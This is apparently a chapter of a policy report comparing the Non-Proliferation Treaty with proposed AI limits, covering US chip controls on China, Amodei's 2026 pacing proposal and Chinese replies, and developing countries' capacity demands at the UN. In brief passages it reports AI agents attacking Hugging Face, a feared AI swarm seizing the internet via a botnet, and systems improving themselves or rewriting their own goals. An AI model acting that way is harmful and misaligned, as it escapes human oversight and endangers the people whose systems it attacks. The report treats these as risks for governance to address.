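The treaty is still unequal, whatever India's motives for pointing it out. Articles II and III impose obligations on non-nuclear-weapon states that they do not impose on nuclear-weapon states. States with no bomb programme have made the same complaints for decades while complying with the treaty. Interest and principle were also hard to separate in India's case. Haksar and his colleagues judged that the treaty harmed India's interests largely because it was unequal, since it allowed China to have nuclear weapons but not India.

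The mixed motive matters more for negotiators. A state that sincerely objects to a treaty's terms may sign if they improve. India's delegation had instructions to treat any improvement as insufficient, so no disarmament clause the superpowers could have offered in 1968 would have persuaded it to sign. Negotiators can test whether an objection is sincere by offering what the state asks for. The superpowers never did this, so India could easily keep asking.

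### What the members gain

Defenders of the treaty reply that states without nuclear weapons benefit most from each other's restraint. If one state in a region builds a bomb, its neighbours have to consider building one too, and all of them may end up poorer and in more danger. They avoid this by all promising not to build one and letting inspectors check.

Belarus, which had Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, made a version of this argument in 1995. According to a United Nations (1995) record, its delegate asked the conference to imagine how much trouble those weapons would have caused without the treaty. He acknowledged that the treaty was imperfect and reflected the balance of interests when it was signed, but called its indefinite extension essential.

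The reply explains why so many states signed the treaty and why most of them supported its extension. It works best for a state whose likely enemies belong to the same class and have also signed. India had neither advantage, because the cut-off date exempted China and Pakistan also stayed outside the treaty. The reply does not answer the complaint about unequal rights, because a bargain can benefit everyone and still give some parties much more than others.

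### What the 2008 waiver taught

Staying out of the treaty limited India's access to nuclear trade. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the US Congress passed a law in 1978 ending nuclear exports to states without weapon status unless they opened all their facilities to inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of exporting countries, adopted the same condition in 1991, and the parties to the NPT endorsed it in their 1995 package. India refused the inspections, and Weiss writes that the loss of trade significantly slowed its nuclear power programme.

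The United States reversed its position in 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a nuclear cooperation deal, and in 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their condition. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, but it alone decides which future plants inspectors may visit. It can also buy foreign uranium for its reactors and save its own for weapons. Weiss concludes that the deal did not limit India's weapons programme at all, although American supporters said that it capped the programme.

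Dhanapala and Kimball (2008), in *A Nonproliferation Disaster*, had urged the suppliers to refuse. Dhanapala had presided over the 1995 conference and was defending a package he had assembled. He and Kimball objected that India would receive trading rights reserved for the treaty's members without accepting their duties, and that the deal would divide states into "good" and "bad" proliferators.

India kept its weapons, stayed outside the treaty and got the trade back, so a state considering whether to join could conclude that holding out works. But it took three decades, and few states could have waited that long. The suppliers also did not make the same exception for holdouts in general. Pakistan had wanted to escape the same condition, Kimball and Rydell note, and the American initiative was for India. The case showed that the leading state will make exceptions for a country it wants as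 a partner, more than that holding out works. For a member that had given up the bomb in return for access to technology, this was arguably worse, because its access depended on politics as well as on its own compliance.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the draft forward.

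The failure was therefore not a revolt by the states without nuclear weapons. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each deadlocked over a single regional issue. The changes to the draft bear more directly on the old complaints. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite quarrelling over much else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Among the passages that disappeared, the United Nations account lists the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Non-aligned states had worried in 1995 that extension would imply this.

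Speaking for a group that includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, Ireland complained that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility. Indonesia said that states without nuclear weapons had met their strict obligations and that the nuclear-weapon states must now meet theirs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that if they ignored disarmament, they should not assume everyone else would keep to non-proliferation. No member announced a withdrawal, and the next conference will be in 2031. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

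### What would carry over to AI

An AI rule that gave states different rights according to what they had already built would draw the same complaint about unequal rights, and the threshold would determine which states complained. If the cut-off were the end of 2026 and Chinese developers had trained a model of the required size by then, China would be in the privileged class, as it is under the treaty's 1967 cut-off, and the objections would come from countries that had hoped to build such models later. If the threshold were slightly above China's level, China would be the main objector, as the strongest of the trailing states.

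The line would also be harder to draw in an AI agreement. The NPT's line depends on whether a state had exploded a nuclear device, whereas negotiators could set a compute threshold almost anywhere. The NPT's cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to test before it. An AI agreement with a future cut-off date would give every state near the threshold a reason to cross it before then.

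States bound by an AI status rule would probably gain less from each other's restraint than members of the NPT do. A country without a frontier developer has much less to fear from its neighbour's first large model than from what the privileged states would go on building.

India's objection to the test ban would apply even to a rule that did not divide states into classes, if the rule set a ceiling below the leader's existing models.

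Trailing states could complain of a broken promise only if the leading state had promised something for later, such as a share of the benefits or an end to the two classes. It would probably have to, since few trailing states would sign otherwise. The promise should be firmer than Article VI, which imposes a duty to negotiate but sets no date and provides for no inspection. The treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 suggests that trailing states should also insist on a fixed term that lapses unless they renew it, and should not give up that term in exchange for further promises. A promise about AI could be easier to check than disarmament if it consisted of deliveries, such as a set number of chips each year.

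The complaint about withheld inputs applies most directly to AI, and states could make it before any AI treaty exists. Advanced chips can train a frontier model or run a hospital's software, much as an enrichment plant can serve a reactor or a bomb. The leading states promised access to nuclear technology before restricting it, but the United States already restricts AI chips and has promised nothing in return. The draft treaty on superintelligence mentioned earlier would offer other countries access to AI infrastructure, which is roughly what Article IV offered for nuclear technology. A government that remembers Article IV would ask how much access it would get, by when, and who could cut it off. It might also notice that Washington is already choosing its partners in AI supply chains, and that India is now one of them.

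## China's case against technology controls and slowdown calls

The United States is bringing India into its AI supply chain, but since October 2022 it has tried to keep the most advanced chips out of China. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, many Chinese critics saw the proposal as another attempt to hold China back. Officials, state newspapers, scholars and at least one well-known engineer objected, though not all to the same thing, and the officials said much less than the newspapers.

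### US controls since October 2022

The US Commerce Department announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips. It intended to refuse most applications. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of that equipment, added their own controls in 2023. Washington has since changed its rules many times, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them.

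| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia designs slower chips for Chinese buyers. |
| October 2023 | The department extends the restrictions to those slower chips. |
| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and puts about 140 more companies, most of them Chinese, on its restricted list. |
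| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces worldwide licensing of AI chips, with countries in three tiers. The Trump administration drops the plan in May. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China, and reverses the decision in July. |
| December 2025 | Trump says that Nvidia may sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with 25% going to the US government. |
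| July 2026 | Nvidia ships some H200s to China. Its newer Blackwell chips stay off limits. |
| Late 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts the chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. |

The July shipments went to companies including Tencent and ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional committee that the quantity was trivial. American policy only partly explains why so little was shipped. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Beijing has avoided the H200 to build up its own chip industry. Beijing apparently cares more about independence from American suppliers than about getting their second-best product.

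China has withheld supplies too. It dominates the trade in rare earths, metals used in missiles, drones and many other products. According to NDTV, Xi used them to make Trump retreat from three-digit tariffs and to stop a proposed rule that would have extended US sanctions to many more Chinese companies. Beijing therefore does not object in principle to withholding supplies. It can say that it was retaliating, which is true in those cases, but that may not reassure a smaller country that needs rare earths.

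### Beijing's words for the controls

Within days of the first controls, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. He was talking about much more than chips, but officials and commentators have described the chip controls in the same terms ever since.

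In October 2023, one day after the second round of US chip controls, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain. China was already presenting access to technology as part of AI governance, while Washington treated chip exports as a national security issue.

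The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation wanted to discuss risk and misuse. According to the Chinese government's account, its delegation also protested American restrictions on China in AI. The United States had a comfortable lead at the time, NDTV notes, and China was still months away from the DeepSeek model that changed foreign opinion of its AI industry. The two governments did not hold another round for more than two years.

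Chinese scholars still link AI cooperation to technology controls. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV before the September 2026 summit that if Washington wanted cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls and company blacklists. He added that China had always wanted mutual political trust before a dialogue on sensitive technical matters. The government has been more flexible, agreeing to a dialogue and an incident channel that month with the controls still in place.

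### What Amodei asked for in September

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for tighter controls on China before he argued for a slowdown. In July he published a post urging the United States not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, to stop smuggling, and to act against industrial-scale distillation. NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China* quotes his reasoning that China makes too few advanced chips to build more powerful models than the United States unless it gets American chips. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would take the lead in AI and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression at home.

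Anthropic was also a party to the dispute. The week before, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop its K3 model. In September Anthropic claimed that Moonshot had also routed nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and passed off the answers as its own. China called the recent American accusations groundless and alleged a double standard meant to stifle competition.

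The slowdown proposal followed on 12 September. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

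He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

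Amodei wanted time for safety work but was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei also argued that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's, as quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that the American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps come to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore repeated his July demands on chips, equipment, smuggling and distillation, and wrote that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible".

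The demands on American companies and the measures against China depend on each other. Most estimates put China's models about six to eight months behind America's. A slowdown that only used up this lead would provide roughly that much time, or somewhat more if Chinese developers also slowed down for lack of new models to learn from. Amodei hoped for a year or two, which would require either a larger lead or China's agreement to slow down, and he was not optimistic about an agreement. He called himself hawkish on China in an interview with CBS News. According to Shultz, who accuses him of inflaming the rivalry, Amodei thought the only treaty the two countries could probably sign was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

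Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the proposal within days. Trump attacked the idea of a slowdown but agreed with Amodei that China must not catch up. His administration has done less against China than Amodei wants. By mid-September it had not imposed sanctions on the companies it accused of distillation, and it was willing to sell China the H200.

### The replies from China

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve no one. He called for open and inclusive development of AI for the benefit of all. In the remarks quoted by The Straits Times and Global Times, Guo did not accuse the executives of protecting an American lead or say whether AI should develop more slowly.

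An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily made that accusation explicitly the same day, calling the executives' remarks a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It argued that curbs on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so the United States now wanted to restrict the models too. It also complained that a global safety framework without China would not be global. Yet it welcomed the planned talks and said that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

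Global Times was harsher. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the paper describing the slowdown call as an attempt to curb China through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". The paper also interviewed several scholars and analysts, who disagreed more than its headlines suggested. Xin Qiang of Fudan University criticised the American government for regulating too little, complaining to Chen that containing China was taking up attention Washington should give to safety. Ma Jihua, the telecom expert, criticised the companies for wanting a slowdown and did not believe they meant it: "No company will actually slow down." Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought talk of runaway AI gave companies a face-saving excuse, since their huge investments had not yet brought them an overwhelming edge.

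Some of the distrust comes from people who build AI. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, published a personal essay on 13 September that spread widely. He wrote that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that frontier systems should be open and cheap for everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the essay. Liu expected AI to match his own skill within a year. He was not enthusiastic about moving fast, but he kept working on AI because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. American staff had described the same dilemma in their open letter that summer. Liu objected to who would be in charge of resolving it.

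American analysts have taken the Chinese objection seriously too. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assumes that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and concludes that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China to encourage a mutual deal, in which it would give up throttling in exchange for pacing. Beijing would no doubt call that containment as well. But a country can escape such a threat by agreeing to a deal, which is not true of controls that stay in place whatever it does.

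### The November essays and the Hong Kong forum

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned his proposal into an outline for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The law would bind companies under American jurisdiction. His position on China had hardly changed. He praised the White House for creating the incident channel and restated his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still thought a full pause undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

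Besides delaying its next flagship model, Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The statistician Olle Häggström was nearly speechless at how short the 14-day wait is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

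Altman wrote in his own essay that OpenAI had slowed its internal development in recent months, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If both companies did what they say, Ma was wrong to predict in September that none of the AI companies would slow down. But they did not slow down much, and investors seem not to have minded, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after Amodei's announcement.

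Several senior Chinese AI figures responded to the two essays in early December, at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. None of them was speaking for the government, although Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," Gao said, according to The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post. He thought regulators should focus on making AI systems trustworthy and should not hold back progress over any single worry.

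Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. The comparison supports Amodei's position at least as much as Gong's, because an airliner cannot carry passengers until regulators certify it, however long that takes. Gong also wants to keep interested parties out of the decision, but those parties are the largest companies in the market, so their influence is hard to separate from market forces.

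### Restraint and denial together

A slowdown combined with tighter controls would put more of the burden on China even if Amodei is sincere about the danger and Li is wrong to call it an excuse, so the Chinese case need not depend on anyone's motives.

In the earlier worked example, the leader starts 10 points ahead and gains 20 a year while the follower gains 25. If the leader slowed to 15 points a year and did nothing else, the follower would catch up after one year. If the leader also cut off chips and held the follower to 15 points a year, the gap would stay at 10 points for as long as the policy lasted, so the leader could slow down without losing its lead. The leader would give up 5 points of progress a year and the follower 10, but only the leader would have chosen to slow down.

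China also had no part in drafting the terms. American companies and their democratic allies would agree on standards in Amodei's second step. Authoritarian governments would join in the third, when the measures and thresholds might already exist.

Amodei's plan, as he summarises it, would keep the export controls in place while the United States and China coordinated, so China would not get them lifted in return. The NPT at least promised states access to civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. China would get a lower risk of catastrophe, which is worth a great deal if the risk is high, but it would get much of that benefit even if only the United States slowed down.

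Chinese negotiators may come to see the methods for verifying a shared limit the same way. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls on AI partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI through the chips it needs. Many proposals for a verified international limit rely on the same idea and would register chips and inspect large data centres. After four years of American rules on who may own which chips, a Chinese official would have reason to ask whether a treaty would replace those rules or make them permanent.

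This case has two weaknesses. Amodei runs a company and cannot offer China terms. The American government can, but it rejects a slowdown and has never proposed the combination that Global Times attacked. The newspaper responded to this problem by claiming that the executives and the White House share a single aim, to contain China. Both do want to stay ahead, but the government wants to go faster while the companies want to go slower, and only the companies' policy would freeze the gap.

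Amodei's demand for controls also follows from the lack of an agreement. If China will not slow down, or if no one can check whether it has, an American slowdown without controls would give China the lead. Someone who fears both runaway AI and Chinese dominance will want slower progress at home and fewer chips going to China, whether or not he also wants to protect his company's market. That reasoning justifies the controls only until China accepts a limit that others can verify. Offering to lift them at that point would answer much of China's complaint. Amodei could still object that chips already delivered would remain in China if the agreement broke down.

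### Arms control as struggle

China's government made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1963. That summer, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China was a little over a year away from its first test, which it would carry out above ground. Its government denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly and constrain other countries, and called instead for a world conference on abolishing nuclear weapons.

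The NPT treated China far better, because its cut-off date qualified China as a nuclear-weapon state. China still rejected the treaty as discriminatory and did not join until 1992. It already had the bomb by then, so its complaint was not simply a cover for wanting one. The complaint may have served other purposes, such as winning the goodwill of the many countries that the treaty barred from having nuclear weapons.

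Chinese military writers have often described arms control as a form of struggle between states. In their view, strong countries use agreements to protect their own advantages and limit the weapons that weaker countries need, while weaker countries use negotiations to resist. An official trained to think this way will consider who gains from a proposal before considering the danger it is supposed to reduce. China Daily applied similar reasoning when it interpreted a safety proposal as a coordinated move by competitors.

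The same attitude appears in China's refusal to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. The first Trump administration wanted a three-way agreement to follow the last American–Russian treaty on long-range weapons. In 2020 China had roughly 320 warheads, while the United States and Russia had about 6,000 each. Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join as soon as the United States came down to China's level, which he knew it would not do. By 2025 China had about 600 warheads, still a small fraction of either rival's total. When Trump raised the idea again that year, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it neither reasonable nor realistic.

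A common ceiling on nuclear warheads at the American level would not have constrained China for years, since China could have built thousands more before reaching it. China still refused to negotiate. One likely reason is that inspectors would have had to count and locate its missiles, and a small arsenal is safer when its size and location are secret. A ceiling on AI training could raise the same problem. Even if it left China free to catch up, verifying it might require showing foreigners how many chips China has and where it keeps them.

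China is much closer to the leader in AI than it was in warheads, at least by test scores. Amodei's proposal also includes a little of what Fu demanded, because the leading companies would slow down first. But they would end the slowdown just before China caught up.

### Limits that Beijing may accept

Chinese leaders have expressed some of the same fears as the American executives. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, told a conference in Dalian in June 2026 that the risks of losing control of technology were increasingly prominent. He warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, as quoted in The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

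On the day Guo criticised the executives for fearmongering, the Standardisation Administration of China released an updated AI safety framework that shared one of their main concerns. It described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and said that AI might develop at a speed and in a direction beyond what humans could anticipate and control. The national internet regulator guided the drafting, so the framework has more official weight than anything newspapers or scholars said that week. However, it called for "attention and vigilance" rather than a limit on the pace of AI development. China does not yet have a comprehensive AI law that could impose such a limit, although Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on the law.

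Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The scientists were not negotiating for anyone, but their rule would restrict the same activity as Amodei's speed limit.

Gao's remarks in Hong Kong were broadly similar. He was willing to restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such a rule would depend on a system's behavior rather than its capability, so a trailing state could keep catching up as long as its systems stayed under control. The rule would slow the leader most if the leader's systems were the first to start improving themselves, so a follower has an obvious interest in it apart from any concern about safety.

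Gao's approach would also be difficult to apply in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, regulators who wait for a system to exceed its design will act too late to prevent it. Amodei wants to slow capabilities down beforehand for much the same reason. A rule requiring tests and a pause before each large step could combine the two approaches, though Gao did not propose one.

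The participants found it easier to agree on reporting accidents, which would not affect anyone's place in the AI race. Gong wanted incident reports to be mandatory and urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones they must report to each other. But by December, the status of the new dialogue and incident channel was unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng might have been expected to follow up on them, but the two did not appear to have met about them at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

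## Developing countries' demand for capacity before restraint

China may hope to catch up with the United States within a few years, but few developing countries expect ever to train a frontier model. Their governments want the means to build, use and regulate AI, and they spent much of 2026 asking for them at the United Nations. The UN calls this help capacity-building, which covers compute, skills, data, finance and institutions such as universities and regulators.

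The Group of 77 and the South Centre made the case most fully. The Group of 77 is a negotiating bloc of more than 130 developing countries. It issues its statements as "the Group of 77 and China" because China supports the group but does not consider itself a member. The South Centre is an intergovernmental organisation in Geneva that advises developing countries.

### What they asked for in 2026

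On 13 January, at the first consultations on a new UN forum for AI, the Group of 77 (2026) said that global discussions on AI governance "must be accompanied by adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer". It said most of this should come from developed countries. The group wanted its members to be able to establish and expand their own AI capabilities, which is more than access to other countries' models.

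In April the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for compute, representative datasets, training and finance. It argued that developing countries are losing the competition for new AI chips and so rely on voluntary outside help, which may create new forms of dependence. It also objected that developers train models on these countries' data and give the countries little or nothing in return.

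Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 when the forum met in Geneva in July, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). The group asked for permanent support for institutions instead of isolated training courses, paid for by voluntary funds. It also wanted the forum to broker practical partnerships and UN bodies to work together better.

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) went further at the same meeting, calling for mandatory technology transfer and for training data to be treated as a sovereign resource. The Centre also said that discussions on AI governance would be "legitimate only if" developing countries had an equal voice in them. The governments' milder joint text calls for all countries to participate meaningfully but does not call the talks illegitimate otherwise.

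### A parallel demand

In both statements, the group demands capacity-building alongside safety. The January sentence comes closest to a condition, but it concerns what must accompany discussions, and the group did not threaten to leave them. In July the group called transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias essential, then added that such principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country could implement them. This is partly practical, since a government with no one who can test models cannot enforce rules about them. Neither statement mentions a ceiling, a rate limit or any other limit on capability.

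No government appears to have said publicly that it would accept limits on frontier AI only in return for capacity. Timor-Leste has asked the General Assembly for both comprehensive AI regulation and investment in the least developed countries, according to Digital Watch, without making one depend on the other. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed shared terms for AI risks and compatible incident reporting before the next meeting, a United Nations transcript shows. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that countries could agree on such technical measures even while the great powers disagree.

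Some governments may hold a tougher position in private. A bloc of more than 130 countries needs wording that every member can accept, which tends to remove sharp conditions. Also, nobody has yet offered these governments a limit they could attach conditions to.

Meeting a parallel demand does not oblige the other side to give anything in return. If rich countries met every request in the July statement, no member of the group would have promised to sign anything, though goodwill might well make them more willing to.

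The demand for capacity also affects how much attention limits get. A week before the Geneva meeting, a UN scientific panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities, IT-Online reports. The Group of 77 welcomed the report because it confirmed that compute, models and expertise are highly concentrated, but the group did not mention the panel's warning. In April, the South Centre had to explain its choice of up to four priorities from a list of seven. It discussed capacity-building, AI's wider effects on society, human rights and open-source AI, although elsewhere it supported common baselines for safety.

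Developing countries are also fairly hopeful about AI. An October brief listed in the South Centre's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* compares speeches at the UN General Assembly in late September, soon after American executives had called for slower development. It finds developing countries much more positive about AI's potential than the Global North. Governments that mainly expect benefits will not be quick to ask for a slowdown, though a country can be optimistic about existing models and indifferent to the next ones.

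### Whether governments ranked capacity first

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. People Matters gives the same ranking and attributes it to the UN, so the ranking seems accurate. However, both outlets are repeating one summary, which does not include the number of governments that replied or the size of the difference.

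The ranking is limited evidence of how respondents weigh capacity against safety, because each could choose up to four themes and no one had to choose between the two. The questionnaire's safety theme, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", also covers far more than the risk of losing control of a frontier model. Someone worried about fraud or unreliable medical software could tick it too.

The ranking does not simply divide rich countries from poor ones, either. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society was the largest group of respondents. Many of the respondents who put safety first therefore probably came from developing countries and disagreed with their own governments about what was most urgent.

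### Who has the compute

Researchers at Oxford University counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025, or about one country in six. Most of the computing power is in two of them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in Epoch's database, and China had about 15%. These shares are rough because the database covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

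Ownership is also concentrated. American and Chinese companies control over 90% of AI data-centre capacity, according to a joint statement by two civil-society coalitions, summarised in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. The coalitions are campaigning for change, so they have a reason to choose a striking figure. Their figure counts capacity by owner, so it treats an American company's data centre in Brazil as American, while Epoch AI's shares count it as Brazilian because of its location. Brazil could tax or inspect that data centre, but the company would decide who used the chips.

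A developing country often has to pay more for its own data centre. According to industry estimates cited by the South Centre, construction in the Asia-Pacific region costs $5–6 million per megawatt at the lower end. Building in Africa can cost 10–20% more per megawatt than the global average, and maintenance budgets can be 15–25% higher in hot climates than in temperate regions. Electricity is also more expensive to generate and distribute in many developing countries.

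The general objection that limits would entrench the gap does not fit these countries well, because most of them, like Laos, are not catching up. The South Centre fears that AI itself will entrench existing hierarchies, with or without a limit. In its account, developing countries are held back by a lack of compute and skills, and a ceiling on frontier training would solve neither problem.

### From two resolutions to Geneva

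The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States drafted the March resolution, which covered safe and trustworthy AI and called for closing digital divides. China drafted the July resolution (78/311), which dealt with capacity-building. Each country co-sponsored the other's text. At that stage even the United States, the leading state in AI, accepted the demand for capacity-building, at least in a document that committed it to no particular sum.

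That September, states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation. It called for an independent scientific panel and an annual global dialogue on AI governance, and asked the secretary-general for ways to finance capacity-building through voluntary contributions. The Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

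American support did not last. The United States criticised the project at the Security Council the day before the dialogue's formal launch that September, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States voted against.

At a summit in New Delhi that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data, affordable compute and supportive institutions in developing countries. He warned that without investment many countries would be "logged out of the AI age", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. The summit's declaration, which 92 countries had signed by March, made wider access to AI resources the first of its seven themes. Guterres's fund remains a proposal, and in July the South Centre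 was still asking for someone to set it up.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva meeting. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary that describes four areas of emerging agreement. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN office for digital technologies, lists them:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
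- Divides in compute, data, skills and institutions persist, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Of the points listed in the co-chairs' summary of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the first two include capacity-building and none includes a limit on frontier development. The summary is the co-chairs' account of the discussion, so it does not commit any government. It also records calls for more investment in compute, data and skills, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

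In two years, developing countries' demand for AI capacity has moved from a resolution to a standing place on the UN's agenda. They had the votes to put it there, but the General Assembly cannot make anyone pay for that capacity.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July, ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries signed the agreement creating China's own body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO aims to promote international cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry mentions no limit on what members may develop.

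The World AI Cooperation Organization's founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia and Cuba, and reports ten African members. No country in the G7 or the European Union signed. Seven more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that by November there were 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement.

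The day after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, the most specific commitment connected with the organisation so far. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South, so its programme closely resembles what the Group of 77 requests at the UN.

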